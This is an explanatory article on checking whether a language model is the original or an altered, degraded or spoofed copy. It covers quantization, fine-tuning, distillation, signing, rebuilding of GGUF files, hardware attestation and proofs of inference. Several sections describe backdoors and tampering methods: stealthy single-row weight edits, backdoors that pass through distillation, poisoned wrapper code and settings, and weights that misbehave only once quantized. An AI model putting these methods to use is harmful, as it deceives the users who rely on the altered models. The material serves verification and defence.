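# Telling an original AI model from altered, degraded and spoofed copies

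## What an original model is and how its copies come to differ

A language model is a program that continues text. Given a question, it computes a probability for every possible next fragment of the answer, picks a fragment, and repeats. The probabilities depend on billions of numbers called weights, which the developer sets by training the model on large amounts of text. Some developers keep the weights on their own machines and sell access to the answers. Others publish the weights, so anyone can download them, alter them and put the result online under the old name or a new one.

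Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, had 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026, according to *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026). A single release can have many descendants. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced the descendants of IBM's Granite 3.1 from what uploaders had declared and found 146 models over five generations. Eighteen were made directly from IBM's model, five by retraining and thirteen by compression, and all the later models descended from two of the retrained ones.

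People have practical reasons to ask where a copy came from. A company that pays a vendor to adapt a particular model cannot easily confirm that the vendor started from that model, as *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) points out. Licence terms also often carry over to models derived from the original. Checking a suspect model's origin requires comparing it with an original, or reference model, which is the model as its developer released or serves it.

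### What a release contains

A released model is a folder of files, and the weights take up nearly all of it. PaddleNLP's *Qwen2.5-7B Files* lists the files for a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The four weight files total 14.2 gigabytes, and no other file exceeds 7 megabytes. The "7B" in the name means the model has roughly 7 billion weights, also called parameters, and each one takes up two bytes.

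Weights are labelled grids of numbers that can't be used without an architecture, the sequence of operations that combines them with the input. A small configuration file gives the dimensions, such as the number of layers (successive stages of the computation) and their width. *Hugging Face Model Repositories* (Wu, 2026) explains that the code for the computation is usually in a separate software library, which reads the architecture's name in the configuration and supplies the matching program. Other serving software has its own code for the architectures it supports, so two machines can run the same files with different code.

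The tokenizer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each one a number. The chat template wraps a conversation in markers showing who is speaking. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* compares two chat models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, built from the same Mistral-7B base. They use different markers, and either one performs drastically worse with the wrong ones. Outsiders also replace templates on purpose. *Qwen Fixed Chat Templates*, for example, offers a replacement for the official templates of several Qwen models, meant to fix formatting errors and stalled agents. A user who installs it gets different behaviour from the same Alibaba weights.

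The serving settings come last. They determine how much randomness goes into choosing each token, how long an answer can be, and what standing instructions precede the user's question. The developer may suggest values, but whoever runs the model chooses them.

### How people change a model

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. Developers commonly publish weights at 16 bits each. A 4-bit weight can take only 16 values, so conversion software divides the weights into small blocks, chooses a step size for each block and rounds each weight to the nearest step. With a step of 0.05, a weight of 0.137 becomes 0.15. Bin Adil and Aamir give about 15 gigabytes for a full 7B model and 4.4 for a 4-bit version of Mistral-7B. The smaller file is a little over a quarter of the size because it also holds the step sizes and keeps some weights at higher precision. Each rounding error is tiny, but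 their combined effect on the answers ranges from negligible to serious. A degraded copy is one that works less well than the original because of compression or faulty serving.

Fine-tuning resumes training on new examples, so that a grid of weights W becomes W + Δ. The size of Δ varies widely. Llemma, a fine-tune of Meta's Llama 2, was trained on a further 750 billion tokens, or 37.5% of Llama 2's own training budget, according to *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025). Nous-Hermes changed so little from Llama-2-7B that Bin Adil and Aamir's software identified the right parent but labelled the model a quantized copy. Quantized copies are also sometimes mistaken for fine-tunes, because rounding weights to 4 bits changes them about as much as light fine-tuning does.

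Fine-tuning with low-rank adapters, known as LoRA, takes less computing power than full fine-tuning. A grid W of 4,096 by 4,096 holds about 16.8 million weights. LoRA leaves them unchanged and trains two narrow grids, B (4,096 by 16) and A (16 by 4,096), which together hold 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the number in W. The model then computes with W + BA. The maker can add BA into W and publish a full-sized model that looks like any other fine-tune, or publish the adapter alone as an add-on. With an add-on, the original's weight files stay intact on the user's disk, but the model's answers change.

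Pruning produces a truncated copy by removing layers, units or single weights, usually with some retraining afterwards to repair the damage. Meta made Llama 3.2-3B partly by pruning Llama 3.1-8B, and Zhu and colleagues identified which layers of the larger model each layer of the smaller one came from.

Merging combines several models into one without training, by taking a weighted sum of their weights: W = α₁W₁ + α₂W₂ + …, where the α's add up to one. The maker of Monarch-7B published coefficients of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30 for its three fine-tuned models (the method also drops some of the fine-tuning changes at random). Merging works because the models usually share a base, so their weights are still close together. Like fine-tuning or direct editing of the weights, it can yield a distorted copy, one whose behaviour someone has changed. People also apply these operations one after another.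 For example, AlphaMonarch-7B comes from Monarch-7B, whose three source models go back to Mistral.

Unlike all of these, distillation trains one model, the student, on another model's outputs. The other model, the teacher, produces them by answering a large number of prompts. The student may learn to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token, or it may learn only from the teacher's text, which requires no more than ordinary paid access. The student can differ from the teacher in size and architecture. No weights pass from teacher to student, so, as Bin Adil and Aamir put it, distillation is invisible to any method that compares weights.

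### One original and five copies

Suppose a developer publishes a 7-billion-parameter model, and five copies appear. A stranger uploads the weight files unchanged under a new name. A volunteer converts the model to 4 bits so that it runs on a laptop. A company fine-tunes it on customer-service conversations. A rival laboratory trains a smaller model, starting from random weights, on the original's answers to many thousands of prompts. Finally, a provider offers a spoofed copy by selling access, under the original's name, to an endpoint (a network address that takes questions and returns answers) that runs an unrelated, cheaper model.

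Four questions apply to each copy. Does it have the same bytes as the original? Does it behave the same way? Does one descend from the other, or do both descend from a common ancestor? Did the same party publish both?

| Copy | Same bytes | Same behaviour | Common descent | Same publisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renamed copy | Yes | Yes, given the same template and settings | Yes | No |
| 4-bit conversion | No | Nearly; someone has to measure how nearly | Yes | No |
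| Fine-tune | No | No, by design, though much carries over | Yes | No |
| Student | No | Similar on the topics its training covered | Disputed | No |
| Endpoint | No, but the user cannot look | No, though a few questions may not reveal it | No | No, despite the name |

Knowing one column doesn't tell you the others. A model with identical bytes behaves differently under a different chat template. Files can also differ without any change in behaviour. Zhu and colleagues note that reordering the hidden units inside a layer, and changing the weights that read from them to match, scrambles the file but leaves the layer's output exactly the same. The student has none of the original's weights, but on customer-service questions it may well answer more like the original than the fine-tune does.

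A model's publisher may not have trained the weights it started from. *Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) documents that NVIDIA's Nemotron series includes some models that started from Alibaba's Qwen weights and others that started from NVIDIA's own. Common descent also doesn't show which model, if either, came from the other. If both are fine-tunes of the same base, neither maker took anything from the other.

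### Whether a student descends from its teacher

Nobody disputes that the 4-bit conversion and the fine-tune derive from the original. On the student, the definitions split.

The networking company Cisco's rulebook, the Model Provenance Constitution, holds that two models share provenance only if a causal chain of weight derivation connects them. Cisco recognises five kinds of link: training that starts from the earlier model's weights, distillation from a teacher, mechanical conversion such as quantization or pruning, byte-for-byte copying, and any sequence of these. It also lists resemblances that do not count as links. OpenLLaMA has the same architecture and tokenizer as Llama 2, but its makers trained it from scratch, so the two are not linked. Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B are not linked either, because the company that made both trained them separately. Chang and colleagues note that formal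 distillation creates a provenance link under the Constitution, but training on synthetic data alone (text or labels that another model generated) currently does not.

The student in the example learned from the original's written answers, so it falls on the line between distillation, which counts as a link to the original, and training on synthetic data, which does not. Causation does not settle which label applies, because either way the teacher's weights shaped the text and the text shaped the student's weights. The line looks like a policy choice. Cisco argues generally for a narrow definition because a broad one, which treated any similarity of design or behaviour as derivation, would extend licence claims to whole architecture families and flood audits with false alarms. Cisco also concedes that synthetic data blurs the boundary and expects to revise the rules.

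Zhu and colleagues, at Stanford, instead treat distilled models as independent. They count two models as independent if they began from separate random weights, even when one learned from the other's outputs, because their test treats only the random start as a matter of chance. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of the Hugging Face ecosystem, likewise requires a derived model to inherit another's weights. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) refers to "lighter customizations" such as fine-tuning and quantization and does not mention distillation in its definition. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, an uploader may name a base model and mark the relation as fine-tune, adapter, merge or quantized, but there is no option for distillation. Bin Adil and Aamir cite a measurement that more than 60% of models on the site have no documented parent.

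For the Gemma models it covers, Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* defines "Model Derivative" to include any model trained on Gemma's synthetic outputs to perform similarly to Gemma. The outputs themselves are not derivatives under this licence.

So a laboratory that trains a student model on Gemma's answers has made a derivative under Google's licence but an independent model under the Stanford definition. The choice of definition can also affect which models a law covers. New York's RAISE Act, which sets safety duties for developers of the largest models, originally covered models distilled from such systems if the distillation cost more than $5 million in computing. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) notes that the act's definition included training on a larger model's output. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amended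 act dropped distilled models from the definition.

For security, the weight-only definition is useful but incomplete. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* cites research showing that hostile prompts tuned on a base model work better on its fine-tuned descendants than prompts tuned on unrelated models, so shared weights are a warning sign. But Chang and colleagues cite work in which specially built backdoors (hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off) passed from teacher to student through distillation. A security team that checked only for shared weights would miss these backdoors.

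In the narrow usage, a derivative is a model whose weights someone produced by changing another model's weights. This definition has the advantage of matching what can be learned from the weights. It excludes the student, which is a distilled model, so evidence that the student was distilled from the original has to come from its answers or from records of its training.

### Access, chance and error

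The checks an investigator can run depend on their access to the model. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls access white-box when the weights are open to inspection, as with a fine-tune that anyone can download, and black-box when the investigator can only send queries, as with an endpoint. Grey-box access lies between the two. For example, a service might return the probabilities behind its answers.

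Answers vary from one run to the next, so comparing them requires statistics. Suppose the original answers "blue" 60% of the time when asked to name a colour. An investigator asks the endpoint 100 times and gets "blue" 48 times. The null hypothesis is the default explanation being tested, here that the endpoint serves the original and the shortfall is due to chance. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the null hypothesis is true. The original would produce 48 or fewer "blues" in about one in 100 such trials, so p is about 0.01. The p-value alone doesn't give the probability that the provider is honest, because that also depends on how common cheating is.

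If the investigator raises an alarm whenever p falls below 0.05, an honest provider will trigger a false positive in up to one test in 20. A false negative occurs when the endpoint serves another model and the test raises no alarm. Statistical power is the probability that the test detects a real difference, and it grows with the number of queries. Against a substitute that answers "blue" half the time, power is 13% with 20 queries, 62% with 100 and 99% with 400. A test of 20 queries that raises no alarm is therefore very weak evidence that the endpoint serves the original model.

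Tests in this field start from opposite null hypotheses, so their results are easy to confuse. An equality test assumes that two models' answers come from the same distribution. A small p-value is therefore evidence that the models differ, and a false positive means wrongly accusing an honest provider of substitution. An independence test, such as that of Zhu and colleagues, assumes that two models come from separate random starts, so a small p-value is evidence that they are related. A false positive in this case means wrongly accusing an honest developer of copying.

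Even a low false-positive rate produces many false matches in a large search. At a rate of 1%, comparing one original with 2.9 million unrelated repositories would wrongly flag 29,000 of them. Cisco treats doubtful pairs as independent, reasoning that a false accusation immediately brings licence claims and incident notices, whereas later reviews and audits can still catch a missed link. That rule is sensible for licence disputes, but someone looking for every model with a known flaw might reasonably prefer the opposite, since each miss leaves a vulnerable model in use.

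A detector's error rates depend on how descent is defined. Cisco tested its detection software on 111 pairs of models, 55 similar and 56 dissimilar, and Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) lists aggressive distillation among the cases. If a detector finds no link between a student model and its teacher, the result is a false negative under Cisco's rules on formal distillation but correct under the Stanford definition.

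## Signatures, file hashes and rebuilding a converted copy

A renamed copy is the easiest kind to recognise because its weight files are byte-for-byte identical to the original's. Comparing digests can confirm this without both sets of files. A digest is a short string of fixed length that a hash function computes from a file of any size. SHA-256, the usual choice for models, produces a 256-bit digest, written as 64 hexadecimal characters. The same file always gives the same digest, and changing a single bit gives a completely different one. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) names the two properties that make digests trustworthy: it is hard to find two inputs with the same digest, and hard to find an input that gives a chosen digest. Matching digests therefore mean identical files, for all practical purposes. A mismatch is much less informative, since a one-bit disk error and an unrelated model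 both cause one.

A digest doesn't identify the publisher. An attacker who can replace a file on a download page can probably replace the digest beside it too. Digital signatures solve this with a pair of linked keys. The publisher signs the file with a private key, and anyone who has the matching public key can check the signature. Nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature without the private key.

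### How a signature binds files to a publisher

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens et al., 2025) describes a standard for signing whole models, developed by the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. The signing program hashes every file in the model's folder and writes a manifest listing each file with its digest. It signs the manifest and saves the result as a small separate file. The user's program first uses the public key to check that the manifest is the one the publisher signed. It then hashes the files on the user's disk and compares their digests with those in the manifest.

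Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) demonstrates the check on a small model from IBM, Granite 3.2 2B. The intact folder passes, but deleting the configuration file makes the check fail, even though the weights haven't changed. Red Hat explains that publishers sign the whole list instead of each file because separate signatures would let a user combine validly signed files that don't belong together.

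The public key has to come from a source the user trusts. NVIDIA publishes a certificate for its models. Sigstore, an open-source signing project, lets publishers sign models without having to guard a long-term key, and its *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes the steps. The developer logs in through an identity provider, such as a company's login service. Sigstore then issues a certificate for that identity, valid just long enough to sign one model, and a public log records the signature and the certificate. The log lets users check the signature after the certificate expires, and lets a company watch for models that an insider has signed in its name.

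Users also have to specify whose signature they expect, because otherwise a copy that a stranger signed under their own name would pass the check. IBM signs its Granite models, though it still describes the feature as experimental, and its instructions name the exact IBM identity to require. Even with this step, a stranger could repost the developer's files with the developer's own signature. The signature would correctly pass, since the developer did sign those files, but users couldn't tell from it who runs the page.

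NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. Signed models carry a "Signed" badge, and users can check the signatures themselves with open-source software. One of these models is a package of Meta's Llama 3.1. The signature shows that NVIDIA published the package, but users are relying on NVIDIA's word that the weights are Meta's.

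Without a signature, a repository name shows only which account the hosting site lists as the owner, and an impersonator may need little more than a name similar to the developer's. The model card (the page describing the model) contains whatever the uploader chose to write. Hugging Face has long let users sign individual changes to a repository, but few did in the site's earlier years. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed changes in 132 of 63,182 model repositories (0.21%) and warned that an attacker could submit unsigned changes under a real maintainer's alias. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) notes that Hugging Face didn't expose its users' public keys, which made signatures hard to check independently, so the researchers had to rely on the site's own display of which were valid.

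The wrong model can also have a valid signature. Kliukovkin (2026) points out in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* that an attacker who controls the storage can substitute an older signed release, perhaps one with a known flaw, or a different model signed by the same publisher. Kliukovkin's proposed check for serving software therefore also requires the expected model name and, where available, the version. The check also fails if the signature is missing, since the attacker could delete the signature file.

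Hashing a model need not add much time. In Kliukovkin's measurements on 140 gigabytes of files, hashing during the download added less than 0.1% to the delivery time, while a separate pass afterwards added 53%. But a check at download doesn't protect against later changes to the files on the user's disk. Gan and Ghodsi argue for checking a model each time it loads, and they built software that hashes it on the graphics processor up to 269 times faster than their baseline on an ordinary processor.

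### What a signature leaves out

A signature protects only the files in its manifest. According to Sigstore's *model_signing.hashing*, its software by default hashes everything in the folder except version-control files, but the signer can exclude other paths. If a publisher signs only the weights, anyone who redistributes the model can change the tokenizer, chat template or configuration without invalidating the signature.

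A missing chat template can make a working model look broken. In *Broken on Arrival*, Patodiya (2026) tested two community conversions of a 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek coding model, both of which lacked a chat template. The serving program used a generic format instead, and the conversions solved 16 and 18 of 164 programming problems. With the model's proper template, the same files solved 98 and 101.

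Someone could also exploit this gap deliberately. Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, paired altered wrapper code (the script that builds prompts and formats answers) with a crafted settings file. Together, the two files changed the model's answers before users saw them. The researchers tested this on fifteen deployed models without changing any weights, so a signature check on the weights would have passed every time.

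Signing the whole folder protects the templates and settings inside it. It doesn't protect the serving software, which usually comes from elsewhere, or the settings that an operator chooses at run time. A user who reaches the model through an endpoint has no files to hash and would need other evidence, such as hardware attestation, in which the machine signs a statement of what it loaded.

### Rebuilding a converted copy

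Signing works best when people run the same files the developer signed, but often they don't. People who run models on their own computers commonly use GGUF files, the format of the open-source program llama.cpp. A GGUF file typically holds a quantized version of the model, usually made by a volunteer or a registry. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) studies whether an outsider can confirm that such a file is a faithful conversion of the weights it supposedly came from.

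The most direct way is to repeat the conversion and compare the results. Liu and Tsai write the converted file as Q = T(W, θ, C, M; E), where T is the conversion and the inputs are:

- W, the full-precision weights, which for GGUF means a 16-bit file that the converter has usually prepared from the developer's release;
- θ, the recipe, which sets the number format for each grid of weights;
- C, the calibration input, or importance matrix, which holds statistics from running the model on sample text and tells the software which rounding errors matter most;
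- M, the tokenizer, chat template and other descriptive data;
- E, the environment, meaning the version of the conversion software, the compiler that built it, the type of processor and the floating-point settings.

Their Independent Verifiability Rate is the share of examined files that a third party can re-create bit for bit from what the publisher disclosed. In August 2026 they took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, dropped two that contained no GGUF weights and checked one file from each of the other 198. None came with all the required information, so the rate was zero.

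This finding is about record-keeping, because GGUF has no field for the build environment and every file was therefore certain to fail the part of the check that looked at its built-in data. Liu and Tsai also searched the model cards. Nineteen gave the llama.cpp release, but none gave the compiler, the processor type or the floating-point setting that mattered. The full-precision weights and the calibration input were both obtainable for 148 of the 198 files, although that count is generous because it includes fine-tuned models even if only the parent's weights were obtainable.

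To find out what was missing, Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild eight files from four repositories of Alibaba's Qwen models. The same volunteer publisher, bartowski, had made all eight and had disclosed more than most publishers do, including the calibration input. Each repository supplied one file of roughly 4 bits per weight and one of 8. Using only what the cards disclosed, they reproduced one of the eight, an 8-bit file. After they supplied two further settings, seven matched exactly on a machine with an x86 processor, the type in most PCs. (They compared the weights and left out the descriptive header, which can contain local file paths.)

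One setting the cards left out was the detailed recipe. They gave only the name of a preset, "Q4_K_M", but for the newer Qwen models the publisher had departed from it and kept some grids at higher precision. An investigator can recover the actual choices from the converted file's header. Recovering the recipe also worked on an IBM Granite model, where the card's information was enough to reproduce 263 of the 363 grids and the full recipe reproduced them all.

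The other setting controls how the software rounds when it multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and calculates 1.23 × 1.45 − 1.78. The product is 1.7835. If the computer rounds that to 1.78 before subtracting, the answer is 0. If it rounds only at the end, the answer is 0.0035. Some builds of llama.cpp round twice and others once. During conversion, the program tries many possible step sizes for each block of weights, and a tiny rounding difference can change which of two almost equally good sizes it picks. The program then writes different bytes, though neither version is wrong.

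On an x86 machine, the newer software rounded twice by default, as the publisher's build evidently had. On an Apple machine, Liu and Tsai had to set this explicitly, and even then they matched only five of the eight files. Two more differed only in blocks where every weight was zero, which the two processors encode differently.

The file that never matched came from an older release of llama.cpp, which is compiled to suit the exact processor it is built on. The best of six attempts matched 170 of the file's 339 grids. Four honest rebuilds of a smaller model from the same release gave three different results, and none matched the published file. An investigator who took a mismatch as proof of tampering would have accused an apparently honest publisher.

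Liu and Tsai recomputed one model's calibration input from the same sample text, and none of its 186 entries matched exactly, although the typical difference was only about 0.005%. Using the recomputed version changed 141 of the converted file's 335 grids. Publishers therefore have to supply the calibration file itself, not just name the text they used.

At least three of the 198 files can be rebuilt by someone willing to guess the environment, so the result of 0 out of 198 doesn't mean that none can be rebuilt. Nobody has measured how many more could be rebuilt this way.

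### Why signing the converted file is not enough

If the person who converts a model signs the result, the signature shows who made the file but not whether the conversion was honest, because someone who inserts a hidden behaviour can also validly sign the altered file. The developer's signature can't verify the converted file either, since it covers different bytes. To connect the two files, someone has to redo the conversion from the weights the developer signed and get the same digest, which works only if honest conversions produce identical files.

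When a rebuilt copy doesn't match the file being checked, an investigator might be able to tell harmless differences from tampering by their size. Liu and Tsai tested this on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. Changing only the rounding behaviour altered 0.22% of the weights in a 4-bit file, typically by 0.014 standard deviations of the weights in the same grid. The smallest possible change to a stored 4-bit value typically moved a weight by 0.27 standard deviations, about 20 times as much. They therefore counted the weights that moved by more than 0.1 standard deviations.

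This worked well when the investigator knew which builds to compare, and it reliably detected random tampering with as little as 0.02% of the weights in a grid. But some pairs of legitimate builds differed much more, with up to 0.19% of the weights over the threshold. An investigator who doesn't know how the publisher built the software has to tolerate that much variation, so an attacker could alter almost 0.2% of the weights, about two million in this model, without being detected.

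A targeted attack needs far fewer changes. The model scores possible next tokens using a table with one row of weights per token. Liu and Tsai made small changes to a single row, each below the 0.1 threshold. The altered model completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". A similar edit changed the answer to a factual question, but a third, aimed at "two plus two equals", failed. Their statistical checks could not detect any of these edits. An exact rebuild would reveal them all, because changing even one weight changes the digest.

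### How many spot checks it takes

Rebuilding a whole file takes time, so it is tempting to check random pieces. Suppose a dishonest converter has altered 0.1% of the units in a file. The investigator picks a unit at random, converts the matching original weights and compares the two. Each check has a 99.9% chance of landing on an untouched unit, so the chance that n checks all miss the tampering is 0.999ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one altered unit, that must fall to 0.05:

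n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2

The investigator needs 2,995 checks. That number hardly depends on the size of the file, as long as the file has many more units than that. A 7-billion-parameter model has about 27 million units if each is a group of 256 weights, so the investigator would check roughly one in 9,000.

The investigator needs far more checks when the attacker changes fewer units. If 100 of the 27 million units are altered, a 95% chance of detection takes about 810,000 checks. If only one is altered, the investigator must check 95% of the file. The edit behind "the opposite of hot is" changed one row, which spans at most six of that model's roughly six million units, so 2,995 checks would find it about 0.3% of the time.

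Spot checks also save less downloading than they seem to. The investigator has to know that the original weights used for each comparison are genuine. An ordinary digest covers a whole file, so confirming even a small piece means downloading all of it, which is about 14 gigabytes for a 7-billion-parameter model. Honest conversions must also agree exactly, or the checks will turn up harmless differences too.

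For these reasons Liu and Tsai favour full rebuilding. They propose that converters sign a manifest of all their inputs, and that independent volunteers repeat the conversion and post the results to a public log. Ordinary users would only need to check the log, and a single honest rebuilder could expose a false file.

Automated rebuilds reproduce over 96% of the software packages in Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, so rebuilding can work at scale. For llama.cpp, most of the disagreement between machines disappears if everyone turns off the single-rounding shortcut. In Liu and Tsai's test, turning it off worsened the model's text prediction by 0.06%, which was within measurement error. A proposal to turn it off by default was still open in September 2026. That change wouldn't cover conversion methods that run on graphics processors, where results may not be repeatable.

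An exact rebuild confirms only that the converted file came from the stated inputs and process. Researchers have shown that an attacker can prepare full-precision weights that behave normally until someone quantizes them. An honest converter then produces a harmful file, and a rebuild reproduces it exactly. Similarly, a manifest can record which calibration input the converter used, but not whether it was a good choice.

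### Faithful conversions that do not work

A conversion can fail badly without any attacker. In August 2026, Patodiya examined the official library of Ollama, a widely used program for running models locally that is built on llama.cpp. The study covered all 305 files, across 15 model lines, that were no larger than 8 gigabytes and held an instruction-following model that can write code. Patodiya first tested each file on 15 easy programming problems, then ran a full set of 164 on those that failed almost all of the 15 even though higher-precision versions of the same model did well.

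Seven of the 305 files, or 2.3%, were non-functional. Six solved none of the 164 problems and the seventh solved six. All seven were 2-bit or 3-bit conversions of models with at most four billion parameters. They came from three models, so they amount to three separate incidents. The count is a minimum, because the method excludes models that score poorly at every precision.

The broken files load normally and produce text at full speed. Patodiya prompted them to write a function that returns the length of a string. A 2-bit version of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B began "program9 demon1 bil mess" and continued to the length limit. A 3-bit version wrote a fluent introduction, the first line of the function and a description of it, but no working code.

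To test whether corruption during conversion or upload had caused the failures, Patodiya downloaded the original weights for five of the seven files and converted them again, without calibration, as the files' own data indicated. The four Qwen files matched the new conversions in all 434 tensors (grids of weights). The fifth, a version of Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, matched in all 197 once Patodiya had set 32 of them to the lower precision used in Ollama's file. Only descriptive data differed. These five files are authentic conversions of the developers' weights, but badly degraded. Patodiya didn't rebuild the other two, from Meta's Llama 3.2-1B, so the cause of their failure is unknown.

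Calibration greatly improved most of the rebuilt files. With everything else unchanged, it raised the 2-bit Qwen file from 0 to between 106 and 113 problems solved out of 164, depending on the sample text. Two of the 3-bit files rose from 0 to between 76 and 89, while the third never solved more than 30. For comparison, Ollama's 4-bit version solved 132. But the smaller Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, converted in the same way without calibration, still solved 13 to 15 of the 15 easy problems. The recipe therefore doesn't reliably predict whether a file will work, and someone has to run the file to find out.

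The first version of Patodiya's study compared Ollama's Qwen and Phi files with bartowski's conversions, which worked, and concluded that Ollama's were defective. But bartowski had used calibration and Ollama had not, so the comparison couldn't distinguish a damaged file from a poor conversion recipe. Rebuilding the files with the matching recipe showed that Ollama's were not defective.

A file from another source may not be an independent comparison. The broken Phi file was also on Hugging Face under three other names. Two of those copies were byte-identical to Ollama's, so comparing digests would reveal the match. The third had the same weights but different metadata, so only a tensor-by-tensor comparison would reveal it.

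Ollama was still serving the five rebuilt files unchanged in October 2026. The 15-problem screen takes about 30 seconds per file on a consumer graphics card, so a registry could easily run it before publishing. Patodiya sampled 66 of the files that passed the screen, and none turned out to be non-functional. The screen can miss milder damage. The 2-bit version of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B passed with 13 out of 15, but it solved only 10 of 49 further problems, while a 4-bit version of the same model solved 28.

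## Hardware attestation and proofs of which model ran

A signature check works on files the user holds, so it can't show what a remote provider is running. The provider in the earlier example, which sells a cheaper model under the original's name, could download the original, verify the developer's signature and never load the weights. Evidence of which model ran can come from trusted hardware, which signs a statement of what it loaded, or from the provider, which supplies a mathematical proof that particular weights produced the answer.

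### Attestation by the hardware

Some server processors and graphics chips offer a trusted execution environment, which isolates a program from all other software on the machine, including the operator's. The chip also holds a private signing key whose certificate traces back to the manufacturer. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, explain how a provider could use such hardware to show which model it serves. In outline, the steps are:

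1. As the machine starts, it hashes each piece of software before running it. The resulting digest is the measurement.
2. The serving program hashes the weights as it loads them.
3. The program creates a fresh pair of keys for the session and keeps the private one inside the protected environment.
4. The user sends a random number, and the chip signs a report containing that number, the measurement, the weight digest and the session's public key.
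5. The user checks the signature, compares both digests with the expected values, and encrypts the question so that only that session can read it.

Without the random number, a provider could replay an old report from when it ran the original. Without the session key, it could obtain a report from one machine and answer from another. The weight digest matters because the same serving program can load any model.

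The user now has to trust the chip maker instead of the provider. They also rely on whoever reviewed the serving software, because a measurement identifies a program but doesn't show that it is safe or does what the provider says it does. A program that secretly forwarded questions to another model would still have a valid measurement.

Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, point out that an attacker may be able to change the weights after they are checked but before the graphics chip uses them. Like Gan and Ghodsi, they hash the weights on the graphics chip itself, but hardware attestation of the result depends on a future Intel feature, TDX Connect.

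According to *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026), the protection also slows language models modestly on chips that support it, such as NVIDIA's H100, but requires no changes to the models' code.

### Releasing weights only to approved machines

Developers can use attestation to control who runs their weights. In September 2026 OPAQUE, a company that runs AI workloads in protected environments, released Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for doing this. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, written by OPAQUE's Imran Siddique, explains the design. The manifest identifies the weights and lists measurements of the software allowed to run them. Both the model's builder and a custodian sign it. The weights stay encrypted until a server sends an attestation report to a key broker, which checks it against the manifest. If the report matches,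 the broker encrypts the decryption key so that only that server can read it. The server must renew its authorisation regularly or stop serving and erase the key.

This evidence is mainly useful to the builder. A customer who wants to know which model answered still has to see the attestation and connect to the machine that produced it.

OPAQUE ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers, according to Pogorelec's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026). The public demonstration uses none of these chips and runs the broker and the server as one ordinary Python process, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. All 91 accompanying tests pass, but they skip the cryptographic check of the graphics chip. They show that the software rejects an unlisted measurement but do not show that real hardware protects the weights. Pogorelec also notes that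 an attacker who has extracted the signing key from a chip can produce signatures indistinguishable from the chip's own, and that researchers have documented physical attacks on such chips.

### Proving the computation

Cryptographic proofs do not depend on a chip maker. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short digest C that fixes the weights W without revealing them. For a prompt x and a random seed r, it then returns an answer y with a proof of this statement:

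y = F(W, x, r), where W is the set of weights fixed by C.

F is the whole procedure, including the architecture, the arithmetic and the rule for choosing tokens. Anyone can check the proof without having the weights, and a zero-knowledge proof also reveals nothing about them.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes the main techniques. A language model mostly multiplies grids of numbers, and each entry in the result is a long sum. The sumcheck method verifies a sum of 2ⁿ terms in n rounds, so a billion terms take about 30 rounds. In each round, the prover sends a short polynomial and the verifier replies with a random number that the prover must use in the next round. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so a false one almost certainly fails at a random point. In practice, the prover generates the random numbers by hashing its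 own earlier messages, so the user receives a finished proof. For functions that are awkward to write as sums, the prover shows that every input-output pair it used appears in a fixed table.

The proof's false-acceptance rate is negligible compared with that of any statistical test. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) bounds the chance of a cheating prover surviving a given round at 2⁻¹⁰³, or about one in 10³¹. The difficulty is the computation needed to produce the proof. zkLLM, a system from 2024, took over 13 minutes to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. Systems from 2026 are much faster, including Solberg's Sable, a system from the company Attestable, and FlashProve, introduced in Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). The figures below come from Xia and colleagues for zkLLM and Attestable and from Solberg for the other two.

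| System | Model | Proving speed on one graphics chip | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens | Under 200 kB |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 135 MiB |
| Attestable | Gemma 4 31B | 53 tokens per second | 4.4–7.9 MiB |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion parameters (16.15 billion used per token) | About 111 tokens per second | 18.8 MB |

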